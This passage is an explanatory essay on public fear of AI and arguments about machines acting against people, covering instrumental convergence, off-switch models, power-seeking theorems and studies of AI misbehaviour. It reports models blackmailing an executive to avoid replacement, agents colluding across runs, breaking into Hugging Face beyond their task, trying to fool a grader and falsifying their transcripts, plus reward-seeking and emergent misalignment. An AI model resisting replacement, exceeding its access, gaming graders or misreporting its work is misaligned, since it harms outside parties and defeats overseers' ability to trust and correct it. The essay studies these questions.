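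A machine's feelings unsettle people more than its ability to plan, which is odd because planning makes a machine more dangerous. A machine that can plan but feels nothing could do a great deal of harm through indifference, while a sad machine that cannot plan would be fairly easy to deal with. Stein and Ohler connect the unease with a threat to human distinctiveness, since people think of empathy as especially human. This explanation fits the results better than fear of attack does.

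### Human likeness

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, but only up to a point. When a robot looks almost human but something is slightly off, liking gives way to revulsion, and liking recovers only once the robot looks fully human. The "uncanny valley" is the dip this makes on a graph of liking against human likeness.

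Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, tested how people reacted to 60 photographs. Ten showed plainly mechanical robots and ten showed ordinary people. The other 40 fell in between, and included robots with a realistic head on a mechanical body and robots that viewers could easily take for people. The 72 participants saw each picture for 12 seconds unless they pressed a button to remove it sooner. Strait and colleagues found a clear uncanny valley. Mismatched features put people off more than doubt about whether they were looking at a robot or a person.

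Half of the in-between pictures showed people, either with bionic limbs or with black contact lenses that covered the whole eye. The valley in this experiment was therefore not purely a reaction to machines, and is hard to interpret as fear of what a machine might do.

Other researchers have found no valley, or have found that people respond best to the most humanlike robots. Strait and colleagues attribute much of this conflict to experiments that used only a few robots, or used computer-generated characters instead of real robots. In a doctoral thesis, Ratajczyk found that people felt more negatively about robots that were more humanlike overall, and that only particular features, especially of the face, had a more complicated relationship with eeriness. Grundke and colleagues note that hardly any of the robots in the research look human enough to fall on the far side of the valley, so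 that side is largely untested.

Likeness may matter more when it comes with superior ability. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, had 311 Americans watch a four-minute video that included an interview with a robot. For some, the robot was Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that replicates its engineer. For others it was NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. Half of each group heard that new robots could outperform humans at tasks such as tennis and chess. The rest heard only that the robots could do these things. Participants then rated how far robots in general threatened human jobs, resources and safety, from 1 to 7:

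| | Robots outperform humans | No comparison with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Android (Geminoid HI-2) | 4.88 | 4.33 |
| Obvious machine (NAO) | 4.25 | 4.49 |

People rated the android as clearly more threatening than NAO only when they were told it could beat humans. The difference was then 0.63 points, or about half a standard deviation. Without that claim, the difference between the two robots was small enough to be chance. The claim made no clear difference to people who had watched NAO. Ratings of the threat to human identity followed the same pattern.

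Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that an obviously mechanical robot may seem more like a tool under human control. But the experiment used only one robot of each kind, so something else about Geminoid, such as an unfriendly expression, could have produced the effect.

People's fears about humanlike robots extend beyond the robots' own intentions. Ferrari describes a study in which 900 Japanese people watched videos of humanlike robots and wrote down their thoughts. Many feared that people would use the robots for evil, or that robots would damage human relationships and identity.

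### Dread and the unknown

Risk researchers have studied fear by comparing one danger with many others. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised this work in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had people rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as how new a hazard is or whether its victims choose to face it. They then looked for ratings that rose and fell together, and found that two dimensions captured most of the pattern.

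*Dread* is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and capable of killing many people at once. *Unknown* risk is high for hazards that are new, that people cannot observe, and that do delayed harm. Bicycles were low on both. People dreaded nuclear weapons but considered them well understood. Microwave ovens, then fairly new, seemed unknown but not very dreadful. Nuclear reactor accidents were high on both dread and unknown risk.

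Dread was the more important of the two for public opinion. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk mostly followed the number of deaths they expected in a year.

Where AI belongs by Slovic's criteria depends on which AI people have in mind, and someone could reasonably dread one kind while using another. A chatbot on a phone should cause little dread because it is familiar and its user can close it at any time. An AI that escapes human control would be uncontrollable by definition, nobody would have chosen to face it, and it could kill enormous numbers of people. It would also be new and hard to observe. These traits put it near the reactor accident, although people's own ratings might put it elsewhere.

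People can also dread a disaster they think is unlikely, which fits the polls, where more people are concerned about extinction than think it likely. Dread may also explain some of the support for keeping AI under human control.

Slovic's dimensions also suggest that the laboratory results on loss of control and unpredictability matter most for this kind of fear. Loss of control is part of dread, and unpredictability is close to the unknown, but a robot face that looks slightly wrong does not obviously belong to either dimension.

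### From eerie robots to catastrophe

The robots in these experiments suggested music, helped assemble a mixer or talked about tennis. Participants were never in danger, and most of them only read a description or watched a video. Kuster complains that much of the evidence on how people respond to robots is anecdotal or comes from a few laboratory studies with limited realism.

Another problem is that ratings of eeriness are weak evidence of how dangerous people think a machine is. A person may shudder at a spider they know to be harmless and feel nothing about a cigarette. The scale that Yogeeswaran and colleagues used is closer to a measure of perceived danger, because it included an item about robots threatening human safety in the long run. But they averaged that item with others, including one about job losses, so the higher score for the capable android could in principle come mostly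 from people who were worried about work.

Human likeness probably explains little of the concern that pollsters record. When Americans think of AI, far more think of chatbots than of robots, and chatbots have no face. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's computers had no face either, but they acted without permission, outside their makers' control and in a way that surprised the public. The experiments on autonomy, control and unpredictability should therefore be more relevant to fear of a catastrophe, but their results are the least clear. The strongest results are about machines that seem to have feelings, which an AI would not need to cause a catastrophe.

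## Why might a capable machine act against people?

A machine with almost any goal could have practical reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and get round people who interfere. This is a more serious argument for expecting trouble than the common idea that a machine would resent people or wish to rule them. Sceptics reply that a machine has no reason to have such feelings, and they are largely right, but the first argument does not depend on feelings.

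### Intelligence does not bring ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accuses people who fear a machine takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argues that human despots get their appetite for power from natural selection, which shaped the human brain but not computers.

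In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue, partly from animal behavior, that intelligence does not in itself produce an urge to dominate. Male Asian elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The females are presumably no less intelligent, but they live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy.

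This seems right, and it fits existing machines. Chess programs have been far better than any human player for years without pursuing anything except chess. But today's AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of rivalry and revenge, so a machine might pick up some of these patterns without having evolved. Pinker also expected plenty of time to add safeguards, because progress in AI was slow and human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been". AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, although his point about motives does not depend on the timing.

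In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom is far more worried than Pinker but starts from nearly the same premise. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a particular beach.

Each side accuses the other of anthropomorphism, or treating something as more human than it is. Bostrom borrows an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about old pulp magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently assumed that aliens would find women attractive, without asking why. People who expect a computer to crave power make the same mistake, and so do people who expect it to show mercy, since a mind without human motives would lack pity and shame as well as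 rage.

Sean Welsh, a researcher in robot ethics, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Should we be concerned about the safety of AI and robotics?* that robots are more likely to become "innocently dangerous idiot savants" than malevolent overlords. Welsh meant this partly as reassurance, but he concedes that a robot could be dangerous without malice. The real disagreement is over whether a machine with a harmless goal would behave harmlessly.

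### The chess robot and its plug

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Steve Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. When nervous visitors ask whether it is safe, the engineer says that anyone can unplug it. But an unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that can work this out has a reason to stop people from reaching the plug. If it expects the engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the engineer, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

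By the same reasoning, Omohundro argues, the chess robot has a reason to break into computers for more computing power and to rob banks for money to spend on books and tutors. It would resist an engineer who wanted it to play draughts as well, because then it would play less chess.

Staying switched on can be an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which cannot do so if it is switched off. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to share several instrumental goals. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word for these goals, "drives", because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file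 it.

Suppose the coffee robot is certain to succeed unless someone switches it off first, and the chance of that is 10%. Its chance of success is 90% if it leaves the off switch alone and 100% if it disables the switch. A robot that cares only about fetching the coffee will therefore disable the switch. It would do so even if the chance of being switched off were only 1%, because disabling the switch would still raise its chance of success from 99% to 100%.

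The example assumes that tampering carries no risk. Let *p* be the chance that someone switches the robot off if it leaves the switch alone, and *q* the chance that tampering goes wrong and ends the errand. The robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *q* if it tampers, so tampering helps only when *q* is smaller than *p*. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 15%, the robot does better to leave the switch alone (0.9 against 0.85), but only because it is bad at tampering. If a better version gets *q* down to 2%, it will disable the switch, and its owner will have learned very little from its spotless record until then.

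Engineers could also penalise the robot for tampering. If they subtract half a point for touching the switch, tampering is worth 0.5 and leaving it alone is worth 0.9. The robot might then lock the kitchen door to keep people away from the switch without touching it. Omohundro thinks makers should build concern for others into a machine's goals. The chess robot is dangerous because its makers gave it only one goal, and sceptics could fairly call that a strange way to build a robot.

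### A robot that is glad of its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues including Dragan and Russell, presents a case in which the conclusion reverses. In it, a robot tries to do what is good for a particular person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide.

Suppose a robot plans to clear out a woman's cupboard, which may contain her late husband's letters. The robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth +1 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −2. She knows what is in the cupboard.

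| What the robot does | If the plan is good (60%) | If the plan is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets her decide | +1 | 0 | +0.6 |

Letting her decide is best, because she will stop the robot only when that is the right thing to do. If she reaches for the switch, she gives the robot information it lacked. In the coffee example, the robot was already certain of its goal, so a person switching it off gave it no more information than a power cut would.

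The result assumes that the robot cares about what is good for the person, that it is unsure what that is, and that she is a reasonably good judge of it. A robot that wanted the cupboard for its own purposes would have no reason to consider her opinion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where the person is a poor judge: a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

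The more confident the robot is, the better her judgement has to be. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, whichever way the truth lies, letting her decide is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) − 2 × 0.4 × *e* = 0.6 − 1.4*e*.

This is above zero as long as she is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If the robot is instead 95% sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 and letting her decide is worth 0.95 − 1.05*e*, so it should let her decide only if she is wrong less than about 10% of the time. A robot that is very sure of itself and thinks people are often mistaken again has a reason to disable the switch.

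Whether a machine resists control depends on what it is trying to achieve, how sure it is, and what it thinks of human judgement, as well as on its intelligence. The game shows that a robot with the right aims would defer, but it does not show whether developers can set these factors.

### Is power useful for almost any goal?

Some philosophers doubt that the argument supports predictions of catastrophe, even for machines with no concern for people. Much of the dispute is about the phrase "almost any goal", which a small example makes more precise. An agent must choose between a left path, which leads to one outcome in which it is switched off, and a right path, which leads to three outcomes in which it stays on. If a goal can rank the four outcomes in any order, three-quarters of possible goals put one of the right-hand outcomes first, and so favour staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues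 proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to check which instrumental goals follow when an agent's desires are random. Gallow found that such an agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires and to prefer choices that leave more choices for later. The other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, did not follow. Gallow concluded that the results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

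Defenders of the argument can reply that these three tendencies are already worrying, since an agent that guards its desires and keeps its options open will not be easy to correct. They can add that nobody chooses an AI system's goals at random. Companies want agents that can work for days on difficult projects, and such projects usually go better with more computing power, money and access. But defenders who make this second reply give up the claim about almost all goals, and their argument then depends on which goals machines will have.

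David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) criticises the use of mathematical results to forecast what real AI will do. An agent may not do something even if it would be useful. A million pounds would help most people with most of their plans, yet very few rob banks to get it. An agent may also want some power without taking so much that humanity loses control, like the coffee robot, which only has a reason to protect its switch for ten minutes.

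The bank example helps the sceptics less than it first seems. People refrain from robbery partly because they would probably get caught and partly because they think it is wrong. A machine with no concern for others would have only the first reason, which weakens as it becomes more capable. Thorstad's point about degree is harder to answer, because an agent with a modest task usually gains very little from extreme measures. It might still take them if it cared only about the last fraction of a per cent, as the coffee robot did, but real systems may not pursue their goals that single-mindedly.

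*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, objects that the argument rests on "contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled". A system might be able to explain why an agent should protect its off switch and still do nothing to protect its own. Whether actual systems behave this way is largely an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it.

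### Blackmail in an invented office

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 AI models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them access to email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads emails showing that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Nobody tells it to protect itself or to threaten anyone. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

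The obvious objection is that Anthropic staged the scenario. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and real inboxes seldom put a threat and the means to counter it so close together. Anthropic acknowledged that this might have prompted the models to use the affair, much as readers expect a detail introduced early in a story to matter later. A model that has learned from millions of stories may simply have continued this one in the most likely way.

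Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation seemed real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This counts against the idea that the models were just playing along with a test, but the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and a model acting out a story might well write that the story is real.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), compare research of this kind with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and too often worked without proper controls. The criticism is fair for some AI research. Anthropic's tests repeated trials and varied the circumstances, so they are more than anecdotes. But they show what models could do in a contrived situation, not how often they would do it in an ordinary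 office. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, a newer model's good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

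### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI test of how well its agents could hack had a real victim. Each agent had to break into a specific piece of software through a specific weakness and bring back hidden data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

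The investigators found that within hours, the agents had discovered a way to produce the right answer to any task without doing the task. But the agents believed that an automatic grader would check how they had got the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so to learn how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

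The agents that attacked Hugging Face were indifferent to the harm. Nobody told them to attack it, and they showed no sign of wanting to hurt it. Their activity there fell sharply when the break-in turned up nothing useful about the grader, though many of their runs also ended around that time. Agents joined knowingly, writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time took part.

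The agents acted much like Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into computers for the sake of chess. They were trying to get a passing score, and they pursued access and information because these seemed useful for that. Their behavior fits self-preservation less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to find out something that would help the others. Bostrom had partly allowed for this, noting that software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. Some agents also had little to lose, because they expected the grader to fail them anyway. But METR also found a general inclination to help "peers", which the chess robot's reasoning gives no reason to expect.

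Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, although those investigators noticed were small and fairly obvious trials. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and that their target was nearly always the grader. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but less so about the consequences, because people rely on the same records.

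The investigation has several limits. The three investigators inferred motives largely from the reasoning that agents wrote down, which may not fully explain why the agents acted. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agents were also taking a hacking test, and most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI called "highly persistent". Agents doing ordinary tasks, such as booking flights, may be much less inclined to break into systems.

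In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives a personal view of the incident. Compared with the cheating that AI agents were doing six months earlier, Cotra says, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra worries that a similar group of agents could aim its efforts at human overseers, keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and bring later, more capable models into it. Cotra expects agents to be able to set up such an operation within about six months.

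"More than halfway" is an intuition, not a measurement. Cotra also says these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan far ahead, and nobody knows how hard it would be for them to fool people for months. One reader of Cotra's article suggested a simpler description, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating and hiding information became useful ways to do that. The reader offered this as an alternative to talk of rogue agents, but it is more or less Omohundro's argument. The agents sound less sinister when described this way, but the danger to Hugging Face is the same.

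### Who finds the argument convincing?

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about the argument before any of this happened (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). He found that one cluster saw AI as a tool that people can control and tended to agree that its catastrophic risks are overstated, while the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop goals of its own. Of all the experts, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 35% agreed that people can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly.

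Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, so many who accepted the conclusion had probably not met the argument under that name. People who knew the term better were a little less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. About one in ten of those invited took part, and much of the small group of safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

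Field's own experiment gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity is the main cause. Participants read either one of three warnings about technology, including one by Russell, or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the readings clearly changed their views. Only 87 people remained by that stage, so the experiment could have missed a fair-sized effect. A short extract may also be too little to change an expert's mind.

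*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin and took questions. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

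More than half of them (54) did not change their answer. The newcomers changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower estimate and none gave a higher one.

These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and many were alarmed before it began. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Some listeners may have felt they ought to raise their estimates after hearing him, although the survey was anonymous. The results suggest the argument can persuade newcomers in an hour, but a good talk by Pinker might persuade a similar audience of the opposite. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to hear one or the other.

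### Forecasts since the attack

Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and opened by claiming that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. The subtitle of Wells's article makes the much stronger claim that AI will probably kill most of us.

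Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year alone at about 10%, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. This is one informed person's judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, spoke at the same event. In *'Sock puppets'*, Shivaune Field (2026) reported that Hinton thinks superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

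Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Wild animals become selfish and aggressive because nobody controls which of them reproduce. Breeders control this and can select for obedience, as AI companies do by keeping the systems that customers like and discarding the rest. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. Writing in May, Boudry thought that AI was still some way from such dangers.

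OpenAI had started every one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face two months later, so the attack was not that scenario. But it counts against assuming that selection by people will reliably produce docile machines. Selection works only if breeders notice bad behaviour and act on it. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

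## How far can developers decide how a machine will behave?

AI developers select for good behaviour, as breeders do, and they have become noticeably better at it since 2025. But they choose only the training text, the examples and the scores, and they still cannot reliably predict which dispositions these will produce. Their clearest successes have been with bad behaviour that someone had already noticed and could measure.

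### Turing's pupil and Wiener's draughts player

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing suggested that engineers build a simpler "child machine" and educate it, rather than try to program an adult mind. A teacher would send it reward and punishment signals, which would make whatever it had just done more or less likely, much as the score did for the cup-lifting robot arm. Turing built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

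Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas a programmer in ordinary computing tries to know the machine's state at every moment. He did not treat this ignorance as a danger, since the teacher could still predict the machine's behaviour to some extent.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener was more worried. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he discussed a program that played draughts. Its makers chose the factors it would consider, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and gave each a weight. The program then reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones it had won. It might, for example, keep the weight for pieces at 3 but raise the weight for movement from 1 to 2. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

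Many people at the time believed that nothing could come out of a machine that a person had not put in, and they dismissed Samuel Butler's warnings on that basis. Wiener thought the draughts program showed they were wrong. He allowed that people could perhaps understand any machine eventually, but a fast machine might finish its work long before they understood it. Being able to stop it would not help if they did not know it needed stopping. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might be bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have ended six months earlier.

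He also imagined a machine that learned to wage war by playing a war game. If the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules even as the country was destroyed. He advised being quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" was the right one.

That advice assumes that people give a machine its purpose. The makers of the draughts program did, and they also chose the factors, so the program set only the weights. The makers of a modern chatbot do not choose the factors, and whatever purposes it has come from several kinds of training.

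### Three stages of training

Developers begin with a network of random weights and a huge amount of text. The network takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the passage is "The computer saw the engineer reach for the plug, so it", and the next token is "locked". If the network assigned that token a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, about 4.6 for 1% and 0.7 for 50%. A procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next token.

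To predict text well, a network has to learn grammar, facts and how various kinds of people and characters tend to behave. When someone asks it to continue a conversation as "an AI assistant", it draws on what it has learned about AI assistants. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this the model's "alignment prior", meaning the mixture of good and bad behaviour that it draws on when asked to play a particular part. Developers choose where to collect the training text and what to filter out, but they do not decide what the network will infer from it about AI assistants, and there is too much text for anyone to read it all and find out.

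In the second stage, developers train the model on examples of an assistant behaving as they would like. People write some of these examples, and other AI models write many more. Some developers also use written statements of character. Anthropic's is a long document called Claude's constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on generated documents that discuss the constitution, much as ordinary articles might, before showing them example conversations. The documents taught the constitution's content better than questions and answers did. The team suspects that a model trained to answer questions about things it has not yet learned may also learn that the assistant makes things up.

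Developers choose the examples a model is trained on, but not what it learns from them. If an example shows an assistant refusing to explain how to make a bomb, the model might learn to refuse requests about bombs, requests about chemistry, or requests from anyone who sounds impatient. More examples can narrow down what it learns, but examples can also pass on traits that nobody sees in them.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through only this second kind of training. It had some odd traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in Anthropic's office scenario. Much of this came from the "teacher", the model that had written the example replies. For some small sets of questions, having another teacher write the replies removed the two traits, but deleting the questions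 did not. Engels and Nanda do not know what in the remaining examples still carried the traits.

Such traits can also last a long time. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers passed a trait from a teacher model through successive generations of models. A keyword check found the trait in 56% of replies after one generation and 21% after ten, but in none of 300 replies from the base model. A measure of the models' internal activity fell at most about half as much. A developer who checked only the replies would therefore underestimate how much of the trait was left.

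The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores, as the robot arm did. Some scores come from a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer. Others come from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but they don't specify how the model should get a high score.

This means a habit can spread without anyone wanting it. Suppose that in 10% of its attempts, a model considers what the grader (the process that scores it) is likely to check. These attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training makes both kinds of attempt more common in proportion to their success, the odds of the habit rise by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 per round. After 20 rounds they are

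(0.1/0.9) × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 4.3,

so about 81% of attempts now show the habit. If it had started at 1%, it would have reached only 28%.

Real training is messier than this, but *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the model's state before reinforcement learning influences what the training amplifies. So earlier training stages matter even if the last one is much longer.

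In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tested it on several models. The hope is that developers who know which part of training is spreading a bad trait can change that part instead of training against the symptom afterwards. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied tasks favour strategies that work on all of them. For example, working out what the grader rewards helps with both programming tests and geometry problems, while a trick for passing one kind of programming test is useless in geometry. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simpler mathematical model, leads to the same hypothesis.

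Models trained in the same way on the same data can develop different characters. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times on the same questions in the same order, letting it choose its own reward after each answer. One run produced a model that claimed to have humanlike feelings, another produced a Party loyalist, and another produced a model that announced that its answer was complete and well structured. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a developer who set the rewards in the usual way would presumably get more uniform results.

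### Bad code and bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and did not tell the user. Unexpectedly, this also changed how the model answered questions about other things. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were seriously bad, such as dangerous advice or the suggestion that AI should enslave humans. The original model hardly ever gave such answers, and nothing in the training examples had mentioned enslaving anyone.

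This is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears in a model after training on a narrow task that did not call for it. Betley's team also trained a model on the same faulty code, but with users who requested it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly bad. The bad behaviour seems to have come from what the code implied about the assistant.

The leading explanation is based on the many characters a model learns from text. A model trained to predict an assistant that secretly sabotages code can improve in at least two ways. It can learn a narrow habit about code, or it can shift towards the sort of character who would do such a thing and pick up that character's other unpleasant habits. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found support for the second account. They identified a pattern of internal activity linked to disreputable characters, which grew stronger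 after this kind of training. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the harm.

The model's state before the narrow training also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity before that training, as it read each test question. The recordings helped to predict how bad its answer to that question would be after the training. The team also tried different training schedules but did not find a good one that taught the narrow task equally well with less general harm.

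Developers can partly remedy this by telling the model during training that the user wants the bad behaviour. This works for the same reason that the computer security class did, which is that an assistant can write faulty code on request without being a bad character.

Emergent misalignment is good evidence that a developer can change a model's disposition by accident, and in a way few people would have guessed. It is weaker evidence that developers cannot control such changes, because researchers learned to detect this one and largely reverse it within months. They were able to do this because Betley's team had asked the model questions that weren't about code.

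### Pleasing the grader

An honest model and one that only seeks high scores will behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one run of reinforcement learning and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

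| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. It was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The ones that changed its behaviour described a grader that rewards honesty, and a developer who saw only the copy that had read them would have thought it very trustworthy.

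Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding tests using documents in which the grader and someone else preferred different styles of code. On average, later versions of the model followed the grader's preference more often, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. When the conflict was between users and developers, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training. So reinforcement learning seems to have increased deference to the grader in particular.

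These were experimental versions with no safety training, and the public never used them. But the effect did not appear when vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 for a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It may have had less of this training than o3, but reinforcement learning apparently does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

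Where it does occur, it is hard to train away, because training has no errors to penalise when a model correctly predicts what the grader will reward. A disposition to do what scores well also doesn't determine what the model will do when nobody is scoring it, or when it mistakes an unscored situation for a scored one, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### What developers have managed to change

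The blackmail experiments of 2025 gave Anthropic a clear failure to work on. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the blackmail came from a gap in safety training, rather than from rewards that had encouraged it by mistake. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools such as email. In the office scenario, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on.

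They then tried several ways to fill the gap, and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three staged temptations:

- Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate from 22% to only 15%.
- When the assistant in such examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.
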